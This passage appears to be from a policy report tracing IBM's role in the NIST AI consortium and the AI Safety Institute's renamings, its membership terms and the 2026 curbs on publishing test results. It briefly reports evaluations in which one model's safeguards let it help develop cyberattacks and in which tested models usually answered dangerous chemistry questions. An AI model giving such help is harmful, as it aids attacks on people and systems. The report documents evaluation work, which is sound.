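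At the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery that rules based on use might not be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery had already said that algorithms used in elections should carry disclosure requirements. Those would work for a campaign or company that wants to obey the law, but a fraudster would not make the disclosures or file an impact assessment. Testing the model and its safeguards before release probably makes more sense for deliberate misuse, and that was closer to the AI Safety Institute's work than to IBM's tiers.

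IBM has a commercial interest in all of this. It sells watsonx.governance, software for managing AI risks, and a post on IBM's community site presented it as a way to address many of the points in Montgomery's testimony. IBM also releases open models, which a licensing regime might burden. Thomas argued that as open foundations mature, value moves to "implementation, reliability, orchestration, trust, and domain expertise", which are largely what IBM sells to its business clients.

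These interests are a reason to check IBM's arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them. IBM published its plan for precision regulation more than three years before it announced the watsonx platform in May 2023, so it did not devise the policy to sell that product. Altman's proposal could also have served OpenAI's interests, since an established developer can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor.

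## What became of the consortium and IBM's place in it

In October 2026, NIST still listed IBM as a member of the consortium, which by then had a new name and different aims. NIST required existing members to sign a contract amendment. IBM has probably signed it, but there is no public confirmation. The consortium seems to have done little in the eighteen months after its December 2024 plenary.

The AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the consortium, was renamed twice. It kept testing models but lost much of its freedom to publish its findings.

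### The changes of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute (Fortune, 2025). Because the administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, Fortune still judged in February that the institute was effectively finished, but this turned out to be too pessimistic.

In early March NIST sent consortium members a revised cooperative research and development agreement, according to Biometric Update. Wired reported, in a story EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and had asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". NIST had also deleted a reference to developing tools for authenticating content, tracking its origins and labelling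 synthetic material, which had been the subject of one of the five working groups.

Smith (2025) called the new guidance short-sighted. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, consistent with IBM's own calls for bias testing. IBM presumably received the same revised text as other members, but whether it signed is not public.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk quoted his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", though he also said that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure. His announcement concerned only the institute, and the consortium was left with the institute's old name.

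### A quiet year for the consortium

No meeting, paper or other result from the consortium has surfaced from between June 2025 and May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong, because NIST did publish an account of the 2024 plenary, but it fits the later period well.

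NIST's wording also suggests a pause. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

In February 2026, however, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association and consortium member, said that CAISI had "already broken ground" by collaborating through the consortium (Senator Young's office, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). This is weak evidence because SIIA gave no example and was promoting a bill to strengthen CAISI at the time.

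NIST was preparing to relaunch the consortium. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using it to develop a measurement science for AI. SIIA was already calling the group the "NIST AI Consortium" in February 2026, and by March NIST had put the new name and the measurement aims on its website. NIST formally announced the change on 29 May 2026. FedScoop traced the new name and scope to the Action Plan's recommendation.

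### What NIST dropped, kept and added

In 2023 NIST wanted members to help make AI "safe and trustworthy". The new aim is a measurement science that will "promote the development and use of AI". NIST also wants the group to support the use of AI in science and promote American AI systems. The subjects of the five original working groups fared differently:

| Subject in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
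| Risk management for generative AI | No group of its own, though one new group supports a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts |
| Synthetic content | No group, but authenticating digital content is a possible area of work |
| Capability evaluations | Continues in a group on evaluation methods and another on chemical and biological security |
| Red-teaming | No group of its own, though one group covers models' susceptibility to attack |
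| Safety and security | No general group, but chemical and biological security continues and cybersecurity is a possible area of work |

The two possible areas of work come from a longer list in the May notice, which PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) summarised. The list restores content authentication, which NIST had reportedly removed the year before. It also includes healthcare, law enforcement, energy, agriculture and the monitoring of systems after release. NIST may set up separate groups for national-security research, with extra rules and with membership at its sole discretion.

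NIST also changed the expertise it wants from members, cutting the list from seventeen areas in 2023 to eleven now. It kept ten of the original areas, including AI governance, explainability and economic analysis, and added security vulnerabilities. It removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which are used to study a system together with the people and institutions around it. The phrase about ideological bias does not appear in the current call for members.

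NIST now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in that call, though the consortium's name still includes "AI". This is only a change of vocabulary. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

### The six task groups and IBM's earlier requests

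NIST divided the consortium's new work among six task groups. Several resemble things that IBM had asked for:

| Task group | Its work | Closest IBM request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Writing early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose, for private standards bodies to develop | Shared standards, developed with NIST (2020) |
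| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifying and ranking the gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Benchmarks and research on measurement (2020) |
| AI Documentation Cards | Writing templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | AI FactSheets (2021) |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Supporting a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST testing programme called ARIA | Impact assessments for high-risk uses (2023), loosely |
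| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks | None close |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Sharing approaches to measurement and evaluation relevant to these risks | None close |

The documentation group is the best match, since a template for documenting models would probably include much of the same information as IBM's FactSheets. If the group publishes one, readers could compare its fields with IBM's, but similarities would be weak evidence of IBM's influence because other developers publish similar documents and NIST plans to draw on "existing best practices".

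IBM's most persistent request had been to settle which duties belong to developers and which to deployers, but none of the six groups is assigned to do this. The zero drafts or the documentation templates might touch on it.

### The amendment, and whether IBM signed

Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their agreements. By late July 2026, NIST had sent drafts to every original member whose agreement was still active.

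IBM appears on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 names, down from the "more than 280" organisations that NIST mentioned in May. NIST most likely removed members that had not signed, which would mean that IBM has signed. But NIST does not explain on the page how it compiled the list. Some members may have left for other reasons, and some of those still listed may not have signed because their lawyers are reviewing the draft. The list is therefore good evidence that IBM is still a member, but it does not confirm that IBM has signed.

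According to the FAQs, each member's agreement has to name every person who takes part, even those who help only informally. IBM's agreement should therefore identify its participants, which no public source has done so far.

The other term restricts publicity. Under the amended agreement, members may publish a set statement that they are collaborating with NIST on measurement science, with a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse products. NIST wrote that "Any further public statements should not be made", although members may repost its announcements and submit articles for clearance. Once IBM has signed, an outsider can infer almost nothing from its silence. The restriction is hard to reconcile with NIST's promise of "open and transparent" work, which was still on its website in March 2026. The agency now plans to give the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes to members.

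### IBM's public positions in 2026

IBM's clearest public statement of the year on federal AI security was about Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Krishna applauded the order and wrote that IBM looked forward to "supporting the federal effort to secure the nation's digital infrastructure" and would continue its own push to secure open-source software. He did not mention NIST, CAISI or the consortium, and he specified no deliverable or date, as in his pledge of February 2024.

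IBM was less visible in support of the institute than in 2024, when it signed two letters asking Congress to establish the institute in law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, and Young's office published endorsements from five organisations, including SIIA and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but none from IBM.

It was also absent from a letter of 21 April in which ARI (2026) and 25 other signatories asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. Congress had given CAISI $10 million for the year, out of $1.85 billion for NIST.

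These absences are only weak evidence that IBM had lost interest. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also signed the July 2024 letter, and none of them signed the April letter or was among the five endorsers. Perhaps nobody asked IBM, or it made its case privately. IBM's public support for the institute is well documented for 2024, but none has surfaced for these two efforts.

The House Science Committee took up the same question on 25 June and voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

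### The dispute over publishing test results

CAISI mainly tested models under direct agreements with their developers, outside the consortium. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, while those with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). IBM was not among these five companies. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, Fortune (2026) reported.

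On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Gizmodo, recounting the story, wrote that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who had told the center to stop publishing its reports. The executive order of the week before had already given NIST, the National Security Agency and others 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

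Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency had an important role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

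No public reply to Budd's letter has surfaced. The closest thing to a government response appeared two weeks before the letter, in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). White House spokesperson Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", and the Commerce Department declined to answer questions about why the order gave CAISI no role, but neither addressed the reported ban.

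The ban was not complete, at least at first. On 17 July NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The White House may have been more relaxed about reports on foreign models, but this is a guess.

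Even these reports seem to have become narrower. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August about accounts that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) noted that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told the center to study this and publish as appropriate.

### Where the two bodies stood in late 2026

By the end of October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director in April within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff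 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

Some of the center's joint work still reached the public. On 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested about 30 models, and that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale is a consortium member, but it developed the benchmark under a separate agreement with the institute, announced in February 2025. The benchmark carries Scale's name, and comparable evidence is missing for IBM.

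The consortium was open to new members and had its six groups, but no output from the groups has surfaced since the planned restart in August. The lack of output is not very surprising after a few months, and the new publicity rules make it harder to interpret.

### Retreat from safety or return to measurement

FedScoop described the consortium's new remit as part of a "trend away from safety". NIST's changes to its list of expertise support this, since it removed safety, fairness and responsible AI and gave adoption a larger place. A writer for Tech Policy Press saw the publishing ban as censorship of a civilian agency whose mission is to advance measurement science. That criticism applies to the institute, but it also weakens the administration's case for the change, because other scientists can't easily check or build on unpublished measurements.

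The more favourable reading is that NIST went back to what it does best, measuring things and supporting voluntary standards, which it did long before AI safety became a political phrase. Much of the security work also continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the institute's 2025 renaming as a continuation of its "core mission". NIST says CAISI's current duties include evaluating risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. In 2024 the institute set up a government taskforce to test AI for national-security risks, and by May 2026 the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

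NIST kept most of the work on weapons and cyberattacks and dropped much of the work on fairness and effects on society. The result is mixed for IBM, which holds that rules should depend on how AI is used. Areas of work such as healthcare and law enforcement fit that view better than the 2024 working groups did. But testing for unfair bias matters most in the uses that IBM called high-risk, such as hiring and lending, and NIST no longer lists fairness among the skills it asks members to bring.
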